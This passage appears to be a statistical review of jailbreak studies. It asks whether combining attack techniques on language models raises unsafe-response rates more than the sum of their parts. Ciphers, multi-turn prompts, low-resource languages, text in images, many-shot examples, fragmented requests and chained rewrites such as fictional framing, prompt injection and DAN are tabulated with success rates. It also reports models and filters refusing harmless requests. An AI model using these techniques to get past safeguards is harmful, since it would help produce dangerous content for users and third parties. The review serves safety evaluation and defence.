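The unsafe-response rate for all requests equals the comprehension rate times the unsafe-response rate among understood requests. Asking for a ciphered reply cut comprehension roughly in half. Among requests the models still understood, it raised the unsafe-response rate by two thirds in single messages and doubled it over several turns. The two effects cancel almost exactly, so anyone who looked only at the first column would conclude that the reply cipher has no effect.

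Extra turns also lowered comprehension more when the reply was ciphered (about 9 points) than when it was ordinary (3 points). The contrast of +0.7 is therefore the net result of two interactions with opposite signs, one in comprehension and one in willingness to answer.

The first column shows how many harmful answers these models gave. The second is more relevant to later models, which Gibbs and colleagues expect to understand ciphers better. But it predicts how later models will behave only if safety training stays the same and models treat newly understood requests like the ones they understood before.

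The sample is too small to settle either contrast. If half of the prompts asked for ciphered replies, the +11.7-point contrast has a standard error of about 9 points. In log-odds, this contrast is +0.4 with a standard error of 0.4. The contrast for all requests has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is compatible with an interaction of 10 points in either direction.

Gibbs and colleagues also compared two versions of the word-substitution cipher, one with random substitutes and one with substitutes that kept the sentence readable. The effect of extra turns differed by less than 1 point between the two versions, whether one counts all requests or only those that were understood.

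### How selecting understood requests can mislead

The labelling rules affect the second column. A refusal always counted as understood, so the group includes models that refused only because a prompt looked odd. An unreadable reply counted as not understood, so the group excludes models that tried to comply but garbled the cipher. A long, compliant answer gives a model more chances to garble the cipher than a short refusal does. Both rules probably lower the unsafe-response rates for ciphered replies, so the cipher's true effect is probably larger than it appears.

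Selection can also create an interaction where none exists. Suppose that half of the requests are simple and half are complicated, and that a model answers 60% of the simple requests it understands and 10% of the complicated ones in every format. In the plain format it understands every request, and its unsafe-response rate among understood requests is 35%. Under either shift alone it understands all of the simple requests but only half of the complicated ones, and the rate rises to 43%. Under both shifts it understands only the simple requests, and the rate is 60%. The contrast is +8 points, although neither shift changed how often the model answers the simple or complicated requests it understands.

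Differences between models can have the same effect. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B understood 87% to 94% of the prompts, while GPT-3.5 understood 25% of single messages and 17% of multi-turn prompts. The ciphered replies in the second column therefore come disproportionately from the stronger models.

A fairer comparison would keep only the requests that a given model understood in all four cells. Gibbs and colleagues did part of this by looking only at prompts that a model had understood both as a single message and over several turns. When only one of the two forms of these prompts succeeded, it was usually the multi-turn one. They didn't publish this comparison separately for ciphered and ordinary replies, but they released their labels, so others could calculate it.

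The cell with neither shift already contains the word-substitution cipher and a sentence steering the reply, so it is far from a plain request. Gibbs and colleagues left out prompts without the input cipher because they almost never succeeded in preliminary tests. Their contrast therefore measures how turns and reply ciphers combine when the input is already in cipher. They would have needed the omitted cells to test whether turns interact with the input cipher.

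They emphasize a different measure, the share of successful prompts that worked in only one form. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. This measure is useful because it shows that similar average rates can hide different failures. However, the percentages are consistent with just 5 and 1 out of 12 prompts, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of these differences would probably disappear on a second attempt.

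### Stacked ciphers

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, found a similar trade-off when they stacked one to six ciphers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fewer of the original requests with each added layer. Its unsafe-response rate rose and then fell, peaking at two layers in its ordinary mode and at three when it reasoned before answering. Adding a cipher can therefore make a model less safe or apparently safer, depending on how many layers are already there and how well the model can decode them.

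### Replies in Welsh and Tamil

Broomfield and colleagues later extended the experiment on conversation turns by asking for replies in Welsh or Tamil. Each pair of figures below gives the unsafe-response rate for a single message, then the rate over several turns.

| Model | Ciphered reply | Welsh reply | Tamil reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40%, 27% | 61%, 30% | 32%, 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26%, 40% | 84%, 72% | 33%, 36% |
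| Claude 3 Opus | 10%, 21% | 11%, 8% | 36%, 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48%, 43% | 48%, 14% | 12%, 8% |
| GPT-4 | 42%, 48% | 58%, 4% | 19%, 3% |

The experiment has no condition with an ordinary English reply, so the only possible comparisons are between unusual kinds of reply. Some of the differences are still very large. For GPT-4, extra turns raised the rate by 6 points with ciphered replies and lowered it by 54 points with Welsh replies, a difference of 60 points. Extra turns lowered the rate for Welsh replies in all five models but raised it for ciphered replies in three.

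This looks like a crossover interaction, but it may have little to do with refusals. By the last turn, GPT-4 may have been less able to follow the task or to write a useful answer in Welsh. Broomfield and colleagues report no comprehension rates for these cells. They also used an automatic scorer here. It gave GPT-3.5 Turbo unsafe-response rates of 48% and 43% for ciphered replies, although the earlier hand labels showed that the model understood at most a quarter of the prompts. Counting a prompt as unsafe if any run was unsafe could explain part of this gap.

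### Welsh text in an image

The image experiments include complete two-by-two tables for language and format, with the harmful phrase in English or Welsh and shown as ordinary text or as text in an image. The baseline below is ordinary English text, and the standard errors in brackets assume that the cells are independent.

| Model | English text | English image | Welsh text | Welsh image | Contrast in points | Welsh images understood |
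|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 24% | 86% | +59 (8) | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 0% | 2% | 18% | +17 (6) | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 3% | 18% | 8% | −4 (7) | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 10% | 6% | 6% | −9 (5) | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 23% | 0% | 8% | −13 (4) | 7.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 72% | 0% | 10% | −59 (5) | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash have contrasts of the same size but opposite sign. For GPT-4o, Welsh alone adds 14 points and the image alone adds 3, but together they add 76. Taken at face value, this would be one of the strongest cases for the threshold hypothesis.

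If GPT-4o understood only 3.6% of the Welsh images, it is very hard to believe that it gave relevant harmful answers to 86% of them. With three attempts at each request, the highest plausible rate would be about 10% if the attempts were independent. Using 10% for the combined cell would make the contrast about −17 points instead of +59.

The scoring probably explains this. The scorer is supposed to give zero to a refusal or a failed decoding and more than zero to any harmful engagement, and Broomfield and colleagues counted every score above zero as unsafe. If GPT-4o misread the image and confidently answered some other question, the scorer may have given the reply a small positive score. One such score in three runs was enough for the result to count as unsafe.

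The comprehension scores could also be wrong, because another model, GPT-4o mini, assigned them. It might count a short, generic refusal as a failure to understand, but that can't explain the result for GPT-4o, whose replies weren't refusals. The safety and comprehension measures also come from samples of different sizes, apparently about 50 and 500 requests, but a gap this large between the results is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who reads Welsh could settle whether the comprehension scores are right by checking the saved replies.

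The unsafe-response rate is also higher than the comprehension rate for four of the other five models, though the gap is tiny for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contrast of +17 is therefore suspect for the same reason. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which understood a quarter of the Welsh images and gave unsafe replies to 6%.

The negative contrast for Gemini 1.5 Flash is easier to explain. The model answered 72% of the requests in English images but understood none of the Welsh ones, so its low rate in Welsh is not evidence about its safety training. The size of the contrast also depends on how the images look. Flash's unsafe-response rate fell from 72% to 28% when Broomfield and colleagues gave the English images randomly colored backgrounds.

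Other combinations of language and images mostly had negative contrasts. With Tamil in a single image, four models were below the additive expectation and two were slightly above it. When the text was spread over several images, all six models were below the expectation in both languages. Comprehension was almost always poor in these cells. Across both languages and image formats, the models understood about 3% of requests, compared with 45% for the same languages in ordinary text.

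The average for images was 8.6% in Welsh and Tamil, compared with 22% in English. Broomfield and colleagues interpret the lower figure as consistent with earlier findings that other disguises weaken the effect of translation. They also mention the comprehension problem, which seems to me the better explanation. The single suspicious result for GPT-4o contributes over 40% of the 8.6%, and without it the average would be about 5%.

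### A cipher in one image or several

Comprehension is less of an obstacle in English, where Broomfield and colleagues also tested a cipher in combination with different numbers of images. The cipher used background colors to show which words stood for which. The following contrasts are relative to one image with a colored background and no cipher, and have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

| Model | One image | Several images | One image, cipher | Several images, cipher | Contrast in points |
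|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28% | 30% | 42% | 67% | +23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 4% | 21% | 46% | +21 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 17% | 25% | 6% | 28% | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 27% | 11% | 24% | +12 |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 38% | 24% | 50% | −8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 25% | 9% | 1% | −32 |

Each cell has about 500 requests, so these contrasts are much more precise than those for Welsh. Four of the six are clearly positive. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, splitting the text across several images made little difference without the cipher but raised the rate by 25 points with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting the text raised the rate by 24 points without the cipher but lowered the rate by 8 points with it.

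A difference in comprehension could still explain some of this. A cipher in one crowded image may be harder to decode than the same cipher in separate images, which would produce a positive contrast without any change in willingness to answer. Broomfield and colleagues publish no comprehension rates for the English images.

### Many examples combined with other shifts

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts containing many invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, which is long outdated. When asked about illegal or regulated goods, the model never responded unsafely with up to 8 examples, but did so 12% of the time with 32 and 57% with 205.

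The researchers then added a second shift to every example and to the final request. An instruction based on competing objectives raised the unsafe-response rate at every prompt length. A string of characters optimized to defeat refusals greatly increased the probability of a harmful reply when there were no examples, but had a much smaller effect in longer prompts.

Anil and colleagues suspected that the string worked only in certain positions. When they optimized a new string on prompts with ten examples and attached it only to the final request, its effect no longer depended strongly on the number of examples. So the apparent interaction came at least partly from how they had combined the two shifts. In the competing-objectives test, a longer prompt also repeated the instruction more often, which complicates that result in a similar way. They published both results as curves, without the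 figures needed to calculate exact contrasts.

They also found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful reply, L, follows a power law in the number of examples, n:

L = C·n^(−α) + K

Changing the two speakers' labels in the examples altered C but hardly affected α. If K is zero, log L = log C − α log n, so the labels and the number of examples have additive effects on log L.

Their effects on the probability aren't additive. For example, if a particular reply has C = 8 and α = 0.5, and new labels halve C, its probability with one example rises from e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, to e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. With 64 examples, it rises from e⁻¹, or 36.8%, to e^(−0.5), or 60.7%. The contrast between these two increases is +22 percentage points, even though there is no interaction in log L. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicates the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, so the law isn't limited to Claude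 2.0.

The content of the examples in a many-shot attack may matter less than the length of the prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using prompts of up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Harmless examples often weakened refusals as much as harmful ones, and in some models even meaningless text did.

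The effect of length depended on the opening instruction. With a safe instruction, the models gave few unsafe responses until the prompt approached its maximum length. With a malicious one, the unsafe-response rate peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum. The sign of the interaction between instruction and length therefore depends on which two lengths an evaluator compares. Kim and colleagues kept only 50 requests, all of which models had refused when given the safe instruction and no examples. The unsafe-response rate in that condition is therefore zero by design, and other requests might show different effects.

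### Fragmented requests in long contexts

Nobody seems to have tested enciphered requests at several context lengths on models from 2026. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which broke requests into fragments that a model had to piece together. It tested 15 models, most from 2025, on 100 harmful requests. Each request appeared either in full or in fragments, followed by the same neutral instruction. The request or its fragments stood alone or were placed at random in 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from old books.

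The table compares full requests with the hardest fragmented version, which has four fragments and a missing link that the model must infer. "Long context" means 64,000 tokens. No model gave an unsafe reply to a full request without the extra text, so the baseline is zero and the additive expectation is the sum of the first two columns. The contrasts have standard errors of 5 to 7 points.

| Model | Long context alone | Fragments alone | Both | Contrast in points |
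|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2% | 7% | 63% | +54 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 1% | 14% | 60% | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 16% | 58% | +42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 26% | 44% | +18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 32% | 48% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 8% | 22% | +14 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0% | 28% | 42% | +14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 72% | 89% | +13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1% | 49% | 56% | +6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 71% | 81% | +2 |
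| GPT-4o mini | 3% | 68% | 68% | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 83% | 87% | −5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0% | 71% | 36% | −35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 91% | 64% | −36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 82% | 86% | −41 |

The average contrast is +7 points, or +10 and +8 for the two simpler kinds of fragmentation, but these averages leave out most of the detail. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, long context alone had no measurable effect, while fragments alone made the model comply with 16 requests it had otherwise refused. With both shifts, it complied with 58. If neither shift ever restored a refusal, at least 42 of those requests needed both.

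The seven models that answered fewer than a third of the fragmented requests without the extra text all have contrasts of at least +14. The models that already answered more had less room to get worse. For Gemini 3 Flash, the additive expectation is 127%, so its contrast had to be negative. On the log-odds scale, the results are inconclusive even for GPT-oss-120b, because its rates for full requests are so close to zero.

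Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer unsafe replies to fragments in a long context than to fragments alone, which the ceiling can't explain. The two models may have failed to find or connect the fragments. Fu and colleagues checked comprehension in three other models by giving them harmless requests in the same format. GPT-oss-20b pieced together every four-fragment request at every length, so its rise in unsafe replies from 14% to 60% can't come from better understanding. The comprehension tests were probably small, since GPT-oss-20b's accuracies are all multiples of 5%.

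The instructions for creating the fragments allowed them to contain parts of the answer, including technical details, whereas the full request contained only the question. Some unsafe replies may therefore have mostly rearranged information already in the prompt. This makes the effect of fragmentation hard to interpret, but it doesn't by itself explain why the effect grew with context length, because the fragments stayed the same as the context got longer.

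Higher reasoning effort reduced the effect of context length. On average across the three kinds of fragments, the long context raised GPT-oss-120b's unsafe-response rate from 28% to 88% at low effort and from 8% to 37% at high effort. Fu and colleagues examined GPT-oss-20b's reasoning and found that the most common failure at low effort was not recognizing the assembled request as harmful. The size of an interaction can therefore depend on the reasoning effort users choose, as well as on the model and the two shifts.

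### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also look safe under combined shifts because it refuses almost everything in an unfamiliar format. Broomfield and colleagues tested this with 90 harmless requests in two formats: colored text split across several images, and the color cipher in several images. The unsafe-response rates below are for harmful requests in the same formats.

| Model | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
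|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.0% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.5% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.5% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 12.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest unsafe-response rate, but it answered only 31% of the harmless requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones, answering 77% of the former and 26% of the latter. Across the six models, those with lower unsafe-response rates tended to refuse more harmless requests, but with so few models the correlation of −0.70 isn't statistically significant.

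Some of these refusals may be misreadings, because the scorer gives both a zero. Without refusal rates for the same harmless requests in plain text, we can't calculate how much the unusual formats increased refusals or whether their effects interact.

Separate filters can have the same problem. Gibbs and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails, a tool that uses a language model to screen prompts, on their ciphered conversations. With GPT-4 as the screening model, it blocked every harmful multi-turn prompt but also flagged 96.1% of the completely harmless ones. A simpler filter of their own, also using GPT-4, blocked every harmful prompt and flagged 2.1% of the completely harmless ones, but it flagged 36% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Both filters blocked a conversation if they flagged any message in it, so each extra turn added another chance of a false alarm.

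Broomfield and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by removing the unusual structure. Their filter has the model restate a prompt in plain English and checks whether it refuses the restated version. On GPT-4o, this reduced the unsafe-response rate from 44% to 6% and raised refusals of harmless requests only from 13% to 17%. With NeMo Guardrails, the unsafe-response rate was 7%, but refusals of harmless requests were 42%. The filter also depends on comprehension, because it can't help when the model misreads the prompt while restating it but decodes it correctly when answering.

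Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model before and after a form of safety training called SafePATH. The training reduced unsafe replies to fragmented requests from 66% to 18%, but raised refusals of ordinary harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2%.

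## All ordered pairs of twelve prompt transformations

Most experiments on combined shifts test combinations that someone expected to work, so they can't show how common super-additive effects are. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead tested every ordered pair of twelve ways to rewrite a harmful request. Depending on the model, only 5% to 14% of the pairs kept both changes intact and got more unsafe answers than either change alone. This range probably still overstates how many pairs are super-additive, because a pair can beat both of its parts without exceeding the sum of their separate effects, and some pairs may have beaten their parts by chance.

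### Twelve transformations on their own

Bugnot and colleagues had a language model rewrite 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English collection, using a separate instruction for each transformation. To combine two transformations, they applied the second to the output of the first. Order matters, so the twelve transformations give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs.

Bugnot and colleagues sent the transformed prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They chose these old models partly because they are weak. Newer models might block every simple transformation, leaving nothing to compare. A reply counted as unsafe only if it broke a usage policy and fulfilled the original request. These are the unsafe-response rates for each transformation alone.

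| Transformation | What it does | DeepSeek | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional framing | Places the request in a story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Gaslighting | Adds false claims that the request is acceptable | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Cognitive hacking | Adds a fallacious argument | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special access rights | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
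| Role-play | Gives the model a persona | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| N-shot examples | Adds examples of compliance | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Forced completion | Starts a text for the model to finish | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Translation | Uses a randomly chosen language | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | Puts the request in cipher | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the request | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
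| Prompt injection | Tells the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Obfuscation | Inserts symbols and misspellings | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fictional framing is far stronger than the other transformations, for which 32 of 33 rates are below 20%. Role-play did little here, although a role-play instruction raised ChatGPT's rate to 72% in the MultiJail experiment. That instruction ordered the model to answer everything, while the role-play transformation here mostly supplies a persona, such as a security expert.

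### Survival and order

A second transformation can erase the first. For example, if someone adds stray symbols to a request and then asks a model to turn it into a story, the model may correct the spelling. Bugnot and colleagues therefore checked every chained prompt for traces of both transformations, using a separate classifier for each. The classifiers averaged 91.7% accuracy on 266 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand. Checking a pair takes two judgments, so if the errors are independent, both are correct about 84% of the time.

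The number of prompts in which both changes survived varied widely between pairs. When obfuscation came first, most pairs had none. Encryption followed by paraphrasing also tended to lose one of the changes. Transformations that add an argument or a false premise survived more often, and pairs with gaslighting kept both changes in an average of about 420 of the 520 prompts. For DeepSeek, the median pair kept both in only 134.

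These order effects arise when the prompt is rewritten, before the target model sees it. A low success rate for obfuscation followed by fiction would be weak evidence about refusals, because most of those prompts no longer contain the obfuscation. Because order matters, any two transformations also have two combined cells instead of one, and so two interaction contrasts.

A prompt that keeps both transformations doesn't necessarily draw an unsafe reply. Pairs that combined prompt injection with obfuscation, translation, encryption or paraphrasing kept both transformations in an average of 338 prompts, but the models gave unsafe replies to only 0.76% of those prompts.

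For each model, Bugnot and colleagues dropped the pairs with fewer surviving prompts than the median. They then applied the best-single rule, under which a pair passes if its unsafe-response rate is higher than that of either transformation alone. Between about 7 and 18 of the 132 pairs passed on each model, or roughly 10% to 28% of the pairs left after the median filter removed about half.

### Why a dominant framing can look like synergy

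Several of the highest rates came from chains that ended in fictional framing, after gaslighting, cognitive hacking, privilege escalation or translation. These rates do not by themselves show synergy, because fictional framing can score high alone. On GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 46.6% alone, while privilege escalation scored 2.8%. If a chain of the two scored 40%, it would be about 37 points above privilege escalation but about 7 points below fictional framing, so adding privilege escalation would have made fictional framing less effective.

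Bugnot and colleagues found that chains ending in fiction often scored much higher than their first part alone, but consistently lower than fiction alone. Chains beginning with fiction generally scored even lower. Fictional framing appears in 22 of the 132 pairs, and each of those must exceed a rate of 47% to 70% to pass.

The paper is not entirely consistent on this point. Bugnot and colleagues write that no pair improved results on all three models, yet their table of chains that begin with gaslighting marks gaslighting followed by fiction as a gain on all three. Both can be true only if the table compares this chain with gaslighting alone. Their discussion also gives fiction followed by gaslighting as an example of synergy, which fits poorly with their finding that chains starting with fiction usually fall short of fiction alone.

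### Passing the test while falling short of the sum

N-shot examples passed the test on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo when they came after translation. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, translation alone scored 24.4% and n-shot examples alone scored 19.2%, so any combined rate above 24.4% was enough to pass. If the model refuses all plain requests, the additive expectation is 43.6%. A chain that scored 30% would pass even though it was nearly 14 points below that expectation and also below the 38.9% that the independent-routes rule predicts.

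The actual contrast isn't available, because Bugnot and colleagues report no rate for plain requests and show the rates for pairs only as heatmaps. They assume the models reliably refuse direct requests. If so, the baseline is close to zero, and the additive expectation is close to the sum of the two single rates.

Pharmacologists have the same problem with drug combinations. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015) point out in *What is synergy?* that the best-single rule never predicts a higher response than the independent-routes rule. They add that researchers tend to favor whichever rule sets the lower expectation, because it makes synergy easier to find. They propose the term "non-interaction" for a combination that has a stronger effect than either of its parts but a weaker one than the stricter rules predict. The 30% chain would probably belong in that category.

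A pair can also pass because its parts work on different requests. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) used an automated attacker with three persuasive framings on 100 requests to Mistral-7B, a small, old open model. After one round, role-play succeeded on 19% of requests, logical appeals on 17% and appeals to authority on 24%. At least one of the three worked on 48%. A prompt that combined the framings and only kept their separate successes would therefore double the best single rate, even though no request needed the combination. Maple and colleagues describe the framings as complementary, but 48% is also close to what three independent attempts at those rates would give.

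When a transformation lowers the rate, the best-single rule becomes stricter than additivity. Suppose a model answers 10% of plain requests, 40% in a fictional frame and 2% in a cipher that it struggles to read. The additive expectation is 32%, so a combined rate of 38% is super-additive but still lower than the 40% for fiction alone.

Apart from such cases, a super-additive pair must beat the stronger of its two transformations. The test can therefore rule out many pairs, although it can't identify which ones are super-additive. Roughly 72% to 90% of the pairs with enough surviving prompts failed it, and few of those can have been super-additive in percentage points as measured. This is the experiment's most useful result, and it is evidence against the threshold hypothesis as a general rule. However, it applies only to automatic chaining, where a second rewrite may weaken the first while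 preserving a recognizable trace of it, or may make the harmful request itself less clear.

### Rates from different sets of prompts

The comparison between pairs and single transformations has another weakness. Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's rate only from prompts in which both transformations survived, but the single rates from all 520. The surviving prompts may come from requests that are easier or harder than average.

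For example, suppose that half of the requests are mild and half severe. Transformation A gets unsafe answers to 30% of the mild requests and 10% of the severe ones, or 20% overall. Transformation B has no effect at all. If both changes survive in 80% of the mild prompts but only 20% of the severe ones, the pair's rate is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%

The pair exceeds its stronger part by 6 points even though adding B had no effect. If the severe requests had survived more often, an effective pair could have failed.

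Bugnot and colleagues introduced the median filter partly because selection can distort comparisons between pairs. The filter removes the least stable rates, but if a pair keeps both changes in 200 prompts, those 200 may still be unrepresentative. A fairer comparison would recalculate each single rate on the requests that survived in the pair. This needs only the models' existing replies, matched by request.

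### Lucky winners

A pair passed if its measured rate was higher, by any amount, than the rate for either transformation alone. Bugnot and colleagues used no significance test, so some pairs could have passed by chance alone.

Suppose a pair has a true rate of 13% and is tested on 200 surviving prompts, while its stronger part has a true rate of 15% and is tested on 520. The standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the pair would have the higher measured rate about one time in four. If all 66 pairs that remain after the median filter had these rates and sample sizes, about 16 would measure higher than their stronger parts. That is 12% of the original 132, within the range that Bugnot and colleagues found, even though every pair in the example has a lower true rate than its stronger part.

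The real pairs are more varied than the example, and reusing the same requests probably reduces the noise somewhat, but a lead of 2 or 3 points still means little. With rates and sample sizes like those in the example, a pair would need a lead of about 9 points to be convincing after a standard correction for 66 comparisons. Each single rate is also a benchmark for 22 ordered pairs, so if one came out too low by chance, several pairs could pass because of it.

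Luck would also explain why no pair passed on all three models. If a tenth of the pairs passed on each model at random, the expected number passing on all three would be 0.13. Bugnot and colleagues instead attribute the differences to each model's safety training. They may be right, but the rewritten prompts may also have differed between models. Survival depends only on the prompt, yet they report separate survival counts for each target model, so they presumably rewrote the requests separately for each one.

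The best evidence of a real effect comes from chains with n-shot examples as the second transformation. These chains passed on both DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 Turbo when the first transformation was gaslighting, cognitive hacking or translation. One unusually low single rate can't explain all six results, because the stronger part of the chain differs between them. For example, in the chains that began with gaslighting or cognitive hacking, the stronger part was the first transformation on DeepSeek but the n-shot examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of the three chains passed on GPT-4 Turbo.

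*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment with better statistical safeguards. It tested every combination of harmful or safe example texts with a neutral instruction or an instruction to imitate them, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers. The interaction contrasts were 66, 52 and 32 percentage points for examples about finance, sports and false beliefs. The researchers specified these three tests in advance, corrected for running more than one, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling the questions. All three intervals were well above zero. The interaction is unsurprising, since imitating safe text shouldn't produce harmful answers, and the paper acknowledges that ordinary instruction following predicts the same result.

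### Combinations written as one prompt

In 2023, Wei and colleagues combined the parts by hand in a single prompt, so no later rewrite could erase an earlier part. Their combination of encoding and two instructions based on competing objectives fell short of the additive expectation on GPT-4 and exceeded it on Claude v1.3. Their tests of longer combinations allow another rough calculation.

Adding rules about writing style to the three-part combination raised the unsafe-response rate from 56% to 69% on GPT-4 and from 66% to 84% on Claude v1.3. If the combination counts as one shift and the style rules as another, the baseline and both single rates are available. Rules that banned long words and punctuation, used alone, produced unsafe-response rates of 22% on GPT-4 and 25% on Claude. If the effects were additive, the combined rates would be 75% and 91%. Both contrasts are −6 points, with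 standard errors of about 14 and 13 points.

However, Wei and colleagues tested two sets of style rules and don't say which one they used in the combination. With the other set, which prescribed a data format, the contrasts would be −19 points for GPT-4 and +9 for Claude. With 32 prompts per cell, none of these four contrasts differs clearly from zero.

The longest combination also asked for content in the style of a particular website and imposed more formatting rules. It scored 94% on GPT-4 and 81% on Claude. The closest single test was a request for a Wikipedia article, which scored 38% on GPT-4. Adding that to the previous combination's score gives an expected 103%, so a super-additive result was impossible on GPT-4. On Claude, the Wikipedia request alone scored zero, and the longest combination scored slightly lower than the previous one.

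GPT-3.5 Turbo answered at most one of the 32 prompts under each of these combinations. It gave unclear replies to at least 97% of the prompts and also failed a harmless test question in the same format, so its low answer rate wasn't due to caution.

Wei and colleagues then ran the two longer combinations on 317 new requests. The longest succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude, which confirms that it was a powerful attack on both models. They didn't test its parts separately on the new requests, so this larger sample can't make the contrasts more precise.

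### Combinations that attackers chose freely

In practice, attackers choose combinations according to the task and what has already failed. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, recorded this kind of behavior among 48 master's students in Rome. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included eliciting biased statements or dangerous information and making the model reveal a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation, and most conversations had more than one label.

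The most effective pair combined prefix injection, which typically tells the model how to begin its reply, with objective juxtaposition, which sets a legitimate goal beside a harmful one. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, or 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 52%. The success rate was 6.4% in conversations with no recognizable technique.

But combined attacks that used prefix injection succeeded 31.1% of the time overall, in 19 of about 61 conversations. Without the 20 conversations that also used objective juxtaposition, the success rate was 32% (13 of about 41), so adding that technique had no visible benefit. Incremental poisoning, which introduces a harmful request gradually over several turns, succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations (33%) where students used it alone, so it did as well as the best pair.

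None of these comparisons can establish what a technique causes, because the students chose when to use it. Skilled students may have favored certain combinations. Some students may have tried a second technique only after the first had failed, which would make combinations look worse than they are. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. Students succeeded 48% of the time on the task of getting the model to break an arbitrary rule. If a pair of techniques that had no effect appeared in 20 conversations, half on that task and half on tasks with a 10% success rate, 29% of those conversations would still be expected to succeed.

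Giarrusso and colleagues recognize the problem with that task. When they exclude it, the most effective composite strategy is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known role-play prompt that combines fiction with instructions based on competing objectives. It succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations. Excluding the task removes one distortion, but students still chose when to use DAN, and 22 conversations are too few to distinguish its success rate from those of the other leading techniques.

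*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the students' best pair among its evidence that "attackers win by recombining components". The conversations show that people often combine techniques, but Giarrusso and colleagues would have had to randomly assign single techniques and pairs to the students within each task to find out whether combining helps.

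## What the experiments have in common and where they differ

Two shifts combined sometimes have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects and sometimes a smaller one, and the direction often differs between models given the same prompts. The table lists the main cases. In one, from October 2026, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*) divided 190 harmful requests into an instruction and its harmful content, and translated neither part, one part or both into Chinese or Spanish.

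| Study | Shifts combined | Models | Requests per cell | Contrast in points | Sign in log-odds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Encoded request, encoded reply | GPT-4, Claude v1.3 (2023) | 32 | +22, +34 | + for GPT-4, within noise | Very few requests |
| Deng and colleagues | Role-play, nine languages | ChatGPT, GPT-4 (2023) | 315 | −0.7, +7.5 on average | − | Role-play stayed in English |
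| Singhania and colleagues | Five turns, six languages | Six models (2024) | 1,485 | +5 to +12 | + | More turns give more chances to fail |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Several turns, ciphered reply | Models of 2024 | About 190 | +0.7 | About zero | Baseline already in cipher |
| Broomfield and colleagues | Welsh, text in an image | Six models (2024) | About 50 in Welsh | −59 to +59 | Mixed | Models rarely understood the Welsh images |
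| Broomfield and colleagues | Color cipher, several images | Six models (2024) | About 500 | −32 to +23 | Mixed | No comprehension rates |
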